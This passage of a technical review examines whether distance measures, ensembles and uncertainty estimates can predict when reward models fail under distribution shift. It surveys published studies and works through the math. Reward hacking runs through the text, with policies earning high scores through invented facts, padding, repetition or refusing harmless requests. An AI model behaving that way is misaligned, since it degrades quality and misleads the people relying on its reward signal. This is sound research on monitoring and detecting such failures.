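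*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for classifiers that are either right or wrong about each input. Only the inputs the classifier gets wrong contribute to the formula, so two shifts of the same size can change its accuracy in opposite directions.

Suppose a reward model does badly on summaries with long quotations and well on everything else. The table compares two new models, one that writes more lists and one that quotes more.

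| Kind of summary | Error rate | Share in labeled set | Share with more lists | Share with more quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 10% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Bulleted list | 10% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Long quotation | 50% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Average error | | 14% | 14% | 26% |

Both new models moved 30% of their summaries from one kind to another. The first model's move had no effect on the average error, while the second model's nearly doubled it.

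### Two bounds and why they are loose

The total variation distance (TV) is half the integral of $|p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}}|$, which is 0.3 for both models in the table. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, so the change in error is largest if the judge is always wrong wherever the new density is higher and always right elsewhere. In that case the integral equals the total variation distance, and therefore

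$$|\text{change in error}| \le \mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{old}}).$$

Nguyen and colleagues state this bound with an extra factor of 2, which is unnecessary for an error rate. If the error rate stays between $a$ and $b$, the bound tightens to $(b-a)\,\mathrm{TV}$, because subtracting a constant from $e$ doesn't change the integral. In the example this gives $0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$, which is exactly the rise caused by more quotations.

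Total variation quickly gets large for text. In the earlier example of summaries that open with "The author", the distance is at least 0.8. The bound then allows the error to change by 80 percentage points, even though the opening phrase may not affect the judge.

MMD gives a similar bound. By definition, no function of norm 1 in the kernel's class has averages over the two distributions that differ by more than the MMD. If the error function belongs to this class, perhaps after subtracting a constant, then dividing it by its norm $\|e\|$ produces a function of norm 1. Multiplying back gives

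$$|\text{change in error}| \le \|e\| \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(p_{\text{new}}, p_{\text{old}}).$$

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the labeled vectors are at −1 and +1, the new ones are at 0, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives an MMD of 0.595. Suppose the judge's error rate is a Gaussian bump of height 0.4 and width 1, centered at 0. Its norm is 0.4, so the bound is 0.24, and the average error rises by 0.16. If the bump is centered at 3 instead, the bound is still 0.24, but the average error falls by 0.02.

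A lab rarely knows the norm, and estimating it would require labels from the region where the new summaries lie. The norm may also not exist, because with a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, a Gaussian bump narrower than about $0.71\sigma$ is outside the class of functions that have one. The median rule sets $\sigma$ to the typical distance between two texts, so the bound gives no guarantee for a judge that fails only on a tight group of similar texts.

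Both bounds also assume that the error function itself stays fixed. If it changes from $e_{\text{old}}$ to $e_{\text{new}}$, the change in error has a second term,

$$\int \big(e_{\text{new}}(x) - e_{\text{old}}(x)\big)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)\,dx,$$

which no unlabeled sample can reveal. A new labeling policy has this effect. So does an encoder that can't tell detailed summaries from padded ones, if $x$ is a vector and not the text itself.

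Even with fixed labels, the bounds are loose because they allow for the worst case, in which the shift moves texts from regions where the judge is right to regions where it is wrong. Reinforcement learning favors responses that the reward model overrates, so it is probably closer to this worst case than most shifts are, but the distance alone doesn't show how close.

### When the vectors move but the scores do not

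Moving a summary's final-layer vector by $v$ changes the reward model's score, $w \cdot h + b$, by $w \cdot v$. If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, the score stays the same no matter how long $v$ is. With 4,096 coordinates, most directions are nearly at right angles to $w$, so a shift in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 1/64 as much as a shift of the same length along $w$.

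Let $w = (1, 0)$, and suppose that half of the new model's summaries have moved by 5 in the second coordinate and 0 in the first. Every measure that compares whole samples will show a large shift if its settings are reasonable. Suppose also that two labs have exactly these vectors.

In one lab, the second coordinate reflects the use of bullet points, which its annotators don't care about. True quality hasn't changed, so the reward model is as accurate as before. In the other lab, the second coordinate reflects invented names, and each summary that moved is worth 2 points less than its score. If two summaries have equal scores and only one has moved, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose the one without invented names $\sigma(2) = 88\%$ of the time.

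The two labs have the same vectors and scores, so any distance, density or plot computed from them is identical. A better encoder might separate invented names from bullet points, but the second lab would still need people to decide which change matters. Looking only at movement along $w$ doesn't help either, because such movement raises the score and is reward hacking only if quality doesn't rise equally.

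### Distance and accuracy in older language tasks

Researchers compared distances with drops in accuracy on ordinary language tasks well before reward models became common. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on one collection of text, such as emails or product reviews, and tested it on others. They tried about 130 combinations across three tasks: labeling each word's part of speech, finding names, and classifying sentiment. They then correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of the distance between the collections, six of which are shown in the table.

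| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |

Cosine was nearly useless for two of the three tasks. The last measure, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, is computed from word counts alone, yet it was close to the best for parts of speech and names and clearly better than the vector distances for sentiment. MMD's results also depended heavily on the kernel. Switching from a Gaussian to a rational quadratic kernel more than doubled its correlation for names but lowered it for parts of speech.

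A correlation of 0.709 explains half of the variance in the performance drop, and most of the other correlations in the table explain less than a third. The 130 combinations also provide weaker evidence than 130 independent ones would, because each task had only five to eight collections, which appear in many combinations. Kashyap and colleagues assumed that a given text would have the same label in every collection, so their results don't cover concept shift.

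Part of the drop in such studies comes from the difficulty of the new domain rather than its distance from the training data. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that scores 90 on its training domain, A, and 75 on a new domain, C. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, so the 15-point drop reflects C's difficulty rather than a failure to generalize. The model trained on C scores 85 on A, a gain of 15 points. A symmetric distance such as MMD is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both the drop and the gain.

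Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two drops, one from the model's score on its original domain and one from the score of a model trained on the new domain. In the example, the first is 15 points and the second is −5. Across seven tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts, they found that moving to a harder domain could often explain a large drop of the first kind. Fine-tuned models did best on their original domain, but language models given a few examples in the prompt often did better on a new one. The same distance can therefore accompany a large fall in accuracy for one judge and a small fall for another.

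Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Curation Matters* that classifiers that give the same answer for everyone could inflate the correlation between accuracy in one state and accuracy in another. They evaluated 4,615 classifier configurations for predicting whether US workers earned more than $50,000, using embeddings of survey records written out as text, and many of the classifiers failed in this way. The accuracy of such a classifier is the share of people for whom its one answer is right, so all the classifiers with the same answer land on a single point in a plot of one state's accuracy against the other's. Anyone relating drift to error across many training runs should first remove the failed runs.

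### Harmful and benign shift

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether detectors can tell harmful shifts from benign ones. Their classifiers were TabPFN and TabICL, networks that are given labeled examples alongside new cases and classify those cases without further training. The 14 data sets included tables, images and text, and other networks turned the images and text into vectors. The researchers counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. They aimed for false alarms on 5% of batches when there was no shift.

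The table gives the share of batches that triggered an alarm, averaged over the seven harmful and the seven benign shifts in the published results.

| Detector | Alarms for harmful shifts | Alarms for benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Distance to nearest neighbors | 86% | 86% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64% | 87% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Low confidence of the classifier | 95% | 55% |
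| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful shifts, but mostly because it gave an alarm for almost any shift. Nearest-neighbor distance gave alarms equally often for harmful and benign shifts, and Mahalanobis distance gave more for benign ones. In one data set, the new cases came from a group with fewer high incomes. Accuracy on these cases rose by 9.4 points, but all three measures gave an alarm every time.

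The results were more encouraging for text. MMD gave alarms for 91% of batches in the harmful text shift and 34% in the benign one. Nearest-neighbor distance gave alarms for 100% and 22%. There was only one text data set of each kind, though, so this could easily be luck.

Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, which briefly retrains the classifier's last layers to contradict their own predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labeled set from the original source. These two goals conflict on familiar data, so the loss on the labeled set stays high. The classifier can more easily meet both on unfamiliar data, so an unusually low loss triggers an alarm.

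With TabICL, CALD had the best balance in the table, but the classifier's own confidence caught harmful shifts just as well and takes almost no extra work. The researchers chose CALD's learning rate for each data set using examples of the shift, which a lab wouldn't have in advance. They report that a fixed rate gave similar average results.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a two-dimensional test that resembles the linear reward model. They moved the inputs along the boundary between two classes, which left the classifier's accuracy unchanged. CALD's alarms stayed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations, but moves of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations triggered alarms. The researchers conclude that a monitor based only on features cannot be perfectly calibrated to harm.

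Confidence falls along with accuracy only if the classifier's probabilities remain accurate on the new data. A reward model that gives high scores to bad responses does not meet this condition. In the example of the two labs, the reward model is equally confident in both because its confidence depends only on the scores.

### KL divergence and forgetting

A similar dispute concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Here the errors are the trained model's rather than a judge's, but researchers again want to predict them from a measure of change that needs no labels.

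In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognize clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. The network could solve the digit task in many ways, because any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict this forgetting and computed the share of the variance that the curve explained.

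| Measure of change | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new model to old | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{new}})$ on the new task's inputs, which reverses the direction of the usual RLHF penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues also supported the link with an intervention. They found the correct labels that would minimize this divergence, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The relationship was weaker in language models, where KL divergence explained 71% of the variance. They compared the full set of measures only in the small network.

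*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found a looser relationship in two small Llama and Qwen models. It compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers. Over 18 runs, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Reinforcement learning always produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. Without the six reinforcement learning runs, the correlation in the published figures falls to about 0.37.

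The relationship between KL divergence and performance loss was even less consistent across training tasks. One Qwen model had a divergence of only 3.0 after learning from its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, yet lost 14 percentage points on other tasks. A Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles and improved slightly on other tasks. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so some of the scatter may be noise.

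In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned larger models on new documents and found both positive and negative correlations.

| Model | Training documents | Forgetting of instruction following | Forgetting of math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Synthetic news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
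| Qwen-2.5-7B | Synthetic news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Each correlation compares only a few training methods, so its value is very uncertain. Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that the biomedical documents generally caused less forgetting, which left less for KL divergence to predict. But if the relationship were as strong as in the small network, it is very unlikely that three of the eight correlations would be negative.

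KL divergence thus seems to predict reasonably well whether reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning will cause more forgetting on a given task, but it predicts forgetting poorly across tasks. The evidence for distances between representations is weaker still, since changes in activations explained only about half of the variance in forgetting even where KL divergence predicted it best.

### Checking a distance against labels

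To find out whether its judge's error increases with distance, the lab has to label some of the new responses. It computes each response's distance from the labeled set with a frozen encoder, then groups the responses into bands by distance. The cutoffs can be, for example, the median and 95th percentile of the distances for held-out labeled responses. The lab then draws a random sample from each band, and people label the samples without seeing the distances or the judge's scores. For a reward model, people choose between two responses to the same prompt, both from the same band.

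The number of labels depends on how small a difference the lab wants to detect. To compare two bands in which the judge's accuracy is $p_1$ and $p_2$, each band needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

labels. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 75% to 65%,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1875 + 0.2275)}{0.01} \approx 325.$$

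Three bands would therefore take a little under 1,000 labels. Detecting a fall from 75% to 70% would take about 1,250 labels per band, and detecting a fall to 55% only about 85.

Labeling errors increase the number of labels needed. Suppose the judge's accuracies against people's considered preferences are 75% and 65%, but annotators independently pick the wrong response 10% of the time. The measured accuracies are then 70% and 62%, and detecting the difference takes about 545 labels per band.

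Bands are especially useful when failures are concentrated in a few unusual responses. If accuracy falls by 10 points in the most distant tenth of responses and stays at 75% elsewhere, overall accuracy falls by one point, to 74%. Detecting that drop by comparing random samples of all responses would take nearly 30,000 labels per sample.

The lab should also have the same people label a sample of held-out responses from the old model. If every new summary has the same flaw, accuracy could be equally low in all the bands, and only the old responses would be a suitable baseline. Responses in different bands can also differ in length and subject, so it helps to compare ones that are similar in length and answer similar prompts. Having two people label some of the same pairs shows whether annotators disagree more in the distant band. If they do, the responses there may be harder to judge, and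 retraining the reward model on more labels may not restore its accuracy.

If accuracy is about the same in every band, the distance is a poor guide to this judge's errors, and the lab would do better to label a random sample of new responses. If accuracy falls with distance, the lab can focus further labeling on the distant band. It should repeat the check at later checkpoints, because training can lead the new model to a different flaw at the same distance.

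## Which measures predict reward model failure

Few studies have compared a distance with human labels throughout a training run, because the labels cost too much. Most have used a larger reward model or GPT-4 instead of people. The simplest measure they tested is the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is a good baseline because it doesn't require representation vectors.

### KL divergence and the gold score

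Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a policy against each small model and tracked the gold score.

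They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Its KL divergence from the policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a gold score of zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

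$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger $\alpha$ means that true quality rises faster, and a larger $\beta$ means that overoptimization starts sooner. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and the second at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest true quality at a KL of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and has lost all of its gain at a KL of 16.

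Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters also reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL. Within one optimization method, KL therefore predicted failure well, but only after the researchers had fitted the coefficients to gold scores. A lab without a gold model would need human labels to fit them.

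Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods. Changes in wording that don't affect quality can raise KL a lot, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior while barely raising it. The relation between the small reward model's score and the gold score was more similar across the two methods. Like early stopping, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

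Later work shows that a KL that is safe for one reward model can be unsafe for another. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes four rounds of training, each starting with 1,000 new preference labels on responses from the latest policy. With the first round's reward model, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL of about 200, but with the fourth round's it stayed positive at the same KL. The policy had only 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million, so that threshold won't carry over to larger systems. But KL depends only on the two policies being compared, so no KL threshold reflects how good the reward model is.

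### The information-bottleneck reward model

A distance measured inside the reward model might do better, since it depends on what that model has learned. The most extensive test is in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector, of 128 or 256 coordinates, before scoring it. For each coordinate, the encoder outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian, and the model draws a value from it. A small network then turns the resulting vector $s$ into a score.

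For a preferred response $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, training maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(r(s_w) - r(s_l)\big) - \beta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s|x_w)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s|x_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The second part penalizes information. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response is noise and adds no penalty. A coordinate with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 for some response adds a penalty of 2.3 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. The encoder therefore tends to keep a distinction only if it improves preference prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

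The outlier measure has four steps:

1. Compute the vectors $s$ for responses from the starting model and from the model after reinforcement learning.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the starting model's vectors, and compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response from them.
3. Convert each squared distance to a p-value with the chi-squared distribution.
4. Report the share of new responses with a p-value below 0.01, the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

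With 128 coordinates, the cutoff is a squared distance of about 168. If the vectors are Gaussian and their distribution hasn't shifted, MOP should be about 1%.

Miao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and used GPT-4 to label which responses to prompts from 15 data sets showed reward hacking. For every model, the hacked responses lay much farther from the starting model's responses than the normal ones did. When the policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4's preference for that policy's responses also fell late in training.

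In a comparison of three distances in the same space, using Llama2-7B on one data set (AlpacaFarm), Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked responses from both the normal ones and the starting model's. With Euclidean distance the groups overlapped heavily, and with cosine distance nearly all values were close to zero. If the vectors varied equally in all directions, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would rank the responses identically. The hacked responses must therefore have moved mainly in directions where the starting model's responses hardly vary. The cosine result looks like an effect of anisotropy, so subtracting a mean estimated from outside data might have improved it.

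Outliers did not reliably indicate reward hacking in the representation space of an ordinary reward model, because many normal responses were outliers too. The number of dimensions may partly explain this. In the earlier example, a shift of five standard deviations in one direction gave an AUROC of about 0.58 in 4,096 dimensions. The same shift would give about 0.84 in 128 dimensions, if the bottleneck preserved it. A lab with an ordinary reward model can't assume that the published result applies to its model.

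Miao and colleagues also used the distance in training in two ways. Stopping when MOP rose gave better policies than training to the end against the ordinary reward model, with or without a KL penalty. The second method subtracted a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from InfoRM's score. For Llama2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers on 57.0% of Anthropic's helpfulness prompts and a KL-penalized model's on 13.0%, with the rest tied. On the harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30.0% and 24.2%.

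### What counted as hacking

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than the one a lab faces. The prompt for GPT-4 listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing harmless requests, and straying from the question. All three are easy to spot, and a lab could look for them directly. A fluent summary with an invented fact would count as normal, so the study doesn't show whether the distance detects such errors.

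Before the test, the researchers also transformed the vectors with a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses easier to distinguish as outliers. The separation therefore reflects the mapping as well as the bottleneck. The researchers kept only samples inside a high-probability ellipsoid to bring the data closer to a Gaussian. Removing the starting model's most unusual responses shrinks the covariance, so some ordinary responses may exceed the cutoff. Computing MOP for held-out responses from the starting model would show whether they do.

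A third problem is that MOP measures distance from the starting model's responses, while the reward model was trained on Anthropic's preference data, which came from other models. MOP is therefore closer to a version of KL in the reward model's representation space than to a distance from the labeled data. The researchers prove that optimizing with their penalty is equivalent to optimizing a pessimistic estimate of the reward, but the proof assumes that the preference data came from the starting model.

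A low MOP is also no longer independent evidence once the distance is part of the training objective, because the policy learns to keep the distance small whether or not that improves its answers. GPT-4's comparisons remain useful in that case. Even without the penalty, the MOP test is one-sided, so it misses a policy whose responses have collapsed toward the mean.

### Closer to the labeled set but less certain

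Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is another sign that their scores may be unreliable. To measure it, a lab trains several reward models on resampled versions of the same labels and compares their scores for each response. If a small distance from the labeled set meant a reliable score, the models should disagree little about nearby responses.

In *Pessimism's Paradox* (June 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues found the opposite pattern. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs from UltraFeedback with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379 for $\beta$, the coefficient that controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to its starting point. They then trained each policy further against an ensemble of three small reward models, using school math problems with known answers.

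From the lowest $\beta$ to the highest, the average cosine distance to the mean of the labeled responses fell from 0.175 to 0.163, while ensemble disagreement rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09. The rank correlations with $\beta$ were −1 and +1, but each uses only three settings. Three values can come in six orders, two of which give a perfect correlation, so chance alone would produce one a third of the time. Three points cannot give a p-value below 0.05, which the study reports for its measure of hacking damage.

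That measure has deeper problems. It divides the ensemble's average score and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the scaled accuracy from the scaled score, and adds up the gap wherever it is positive. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, in order of $\beta$. But the gap was negative for most of training, so accuracy had grown more than the ensemble's score relative to their starting values. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million.

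A gap that large probably means the measured starting accuracy was zero. The formula would then divide by about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, a safeguard against division by zero, and turn an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. Any later accuracy above zero would make the gap hugely negative, so the measure could hardly detect hacking in this run, and its low total would not be evidence of safety.

The proposed explanation, that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied, is also weak. All three policies had entropy between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with $\beta$. The study therefore doesn't establish that staying close to the starting policy increases reward hacking. It does offer one small example in which responses moved closer to the labeled set, as measured by cosine, while the reward models disagreed more. Cosine also failed to identify the problem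 responses in Miao and colleagues' comparison.

### Disagreement and last-layer uncertainty

Ensemble disagreement detects only errors that the reward models don't share. If every model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, they will all give a padded summary a high score, and disagreement will be low. Labs commonly penalize disagreement by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average score, or by optimizing the lowest score in the ensemble.

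The benefit of combining reward models seems to depend on their size. Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. When each model had 70 million parameters, optimizing their average score did no better than using only the latest model. With 160 million parameters each, optimizing either the average or the lowest score produced much better policies, close to those from the best method in the study by the fourth round.

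Running several reward models takes a lot of memory. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive an uncertainty estimate from one model's last layer. If $e$ is the last-layer vector of a response, they define

$$U = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{labeled responses}} e_i e_i^\top,$$

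where $b$ depends on the labeled data and the chosen confidence level, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $M$ invertible.

Suppose the labeled vectors give $M$ the diagonal entries 100 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. A response at (1, 0) then has an uncertainty $U$ of $0.1b$, and one at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $b$, because the labels constrain the reward model's weight ten times as tightly in the first direction as in the second. $U$ is close to a Mahalanobis distance, but it is measured from the origin instead of the mean, and it shrinks as the labeled set grows because $M$ is a sum. With 100 times as many similar labels, $U$ is about a tenth as large if $b$ stays the same.

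The link to errors comes from the linear layer at the top of a reward model. Let $\hat w$ be the learned weights and $w^*$ the best possible ones. The part of the score error that comes from the weights is $|e \cdot (w^* - \hat w)|$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|e \cdot (w^* - \hat w)| \le \sqrt{(w^*-\hat w)^\top M (w^*-\hat w)}\;\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}.$$

With high probability, the first factor is at most $b$, so the product is at most $U$. The full bound also contains a constant for errors that no choice of weights could fix. If an invented fact doesn't affect $e$, its error is part of this constant and $U$ doesn't change. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, so the bound is only a rough guide for real networks.

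The formula can also give a response low uncertainty when the preference labels don't determine its reward. Suppose the two summaries of each post are always equally long, but length varies from post to post. Length then contributes a lot to $M$, so a long summary gets a low uncertainty. But the labels never involved comparing a long summary with a short one, so they leave the weight on length undetermined. Using the differences between the two responses to each prompt in $M$ would avoid this. Miao and colleagues start their proof from those differences but then replace them with single responses by assuming that two responses to the same prompt are independent.

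Zhang and colleagues report that, in a synthetic setup with known true rewards, $U$ tracked the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward, and so signaled overoptimization. Computing $U$ takes about as much work as computing a Mahalanobis distance.

Zhang and colleagues train the policy to maximize its average reward under the single set of plausible weights that makes that average lowest. This can penalize the policy less than penalizing each response separately. Suppose two responses have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the weight on the second coordinate is uncertain. Separate penalties would lower both scores, but the joint penalty is much smaller because the uncertain parts cancel in the average vector, (1, 0). They also compare the policy with a set of acceptable reference answers to keep the method from becoming too cautious.

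### A learned measure of novelty

Penalties on the whole policy, such as KL, treat every unusual response alike, including unusually good ones. This is the objection of Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, who instead give each response its own novelty score. They train a small network $P$ to predict the reward model's hidden state $T$ for typical responses from the policy. Their adjusted score is

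$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2.$$

The prediction error should be small for familiar responses and large for unfamiliar ones. This method subtracts the error from the reward, whereas exploration methods in reinforcement learning use it as a reward for curiosity.

Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

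| Rule for choosing an answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Lowest novelty | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward minus novelty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The reward model's accuracy fell on all three sets as it chose from more answers. The novelty penalty prevented most of this drop on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward score. This shows that familiar answers were more often right, but not that the reward model's errors were concentrated in unfamiliar ones.

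Formatting may explain part of the result. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, and Yu and colleagues think this is probably why it looked unfamiliar. Checking for that line would catch such cases using almost no compute. Open-ended tasks like summarizing posts have no such line, and the experiments don't cover them.

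The choice of representation had a large effect on accuracy. When the predictor learned to match a random network instead of the reward model, the best final accuracy on GSM8K was 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. The larger predictors had about half the prediction error of the small ones but lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2%), apparently because they had also learned to predict the hidden states of unfamiliar responses. The training loss is therefore a poor guide to how well such a detector works.

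### Comparing distributions of scores

Wolf and colleagues applied MMD to scores instead of text vectors. Every 300 training steps, they collected the policy's responses to 2,000 held-out prompts and scored them with both the reward model and a larger gold model. They rescaled each set of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then computed the MMD between the two sets with a Gaussian kernel.

The MMD fell at first, then rose again at high KL in all four rounds. It rose fastest in the first round, where overoptimization was also worst. The measure therefore responded to a mismatch that grew as the policy drifted. It is more useful for research than for monitoring, because a lab with gold scores for every response could compare the scores directly.

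Comparing the reward model's scores directly with the gold scores would also be more informative. If the gold scores are symmetric around zero and the reward model flips the sign of every score, the two distributions are identical and the MMD is zero, although every ranking is wrong. Rescaling also hides a reward model that overrates all responses by two points. In a milder case from the results, training the reward model on only the newest labels gave a consistently low MMD by the fourth round, but training it on the labels from all rounds gave higher gold scores.

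### Accuracy on other preferences

A more direct way to study failure is to test a reward model's accuracy on data from another source, as LeVine and colleagues did with translated summaries. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used six preference data sets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained reward models on one data set and tested them on the other two of the same kind, which differ in their prompts, writing styles and annotation rules. A small model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters produced the training labels, and a model with 8 billion parameters learned from them.

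Good in-distribution results didn't guarantee good results on other datasets. One Qwen model, trained on the HelpSteer3 data, beat its small teacher by 0.33 percentage points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.69 on UltraFeedback, but was 2.61 points worse than the teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Concept shift may explain part of that gap, since the datasets' annotation rules differ.

Le and colleagues suspected that training had pulled the large model's representations toward features specific to one data set. They added a penalty on the average squared distance between the reward model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy from before training. The penalty limits drift in the encoder but not in the text, and it covers only response tokens, by default in the last layer.

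This anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. With UltraFeedback as the training data, it raised the large model's lead over its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. The Qwen model that fell 2.61 points behind its teacher was also anchored, so the penalty doesn't make every transfer work. The results support the idea that excessive encoder drift harms a reward model, but Le and colleagues changed the drift through training rather than using its size to predict errors.

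The bottleneck in InfoRM had a similar effect. On four benchmarks from outside the training data, Miao and colleagues found that InfoRM was 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary reward model, depending on the benchmark and the language model. On test data from the training source, the difference ranged from −0.4 to +2.4 points.

Domain-invariant training goes further by adapting the encoder until a classifier can no longer distinguish labeled responses from new ones. This makes the measured distance small whether or not the judge works, so a small distance is no longer evidence that it does. Invariance can also cause errors. Suppose half the labeled responses are good and the judge classifies every labeled response correctly, while 90% of the new responses are good. If the encoder gives both sets the same distribution of vectors, the judge will classify half the new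 responses as bad when only 10% are, so it will be wrong about at least 40% of them.

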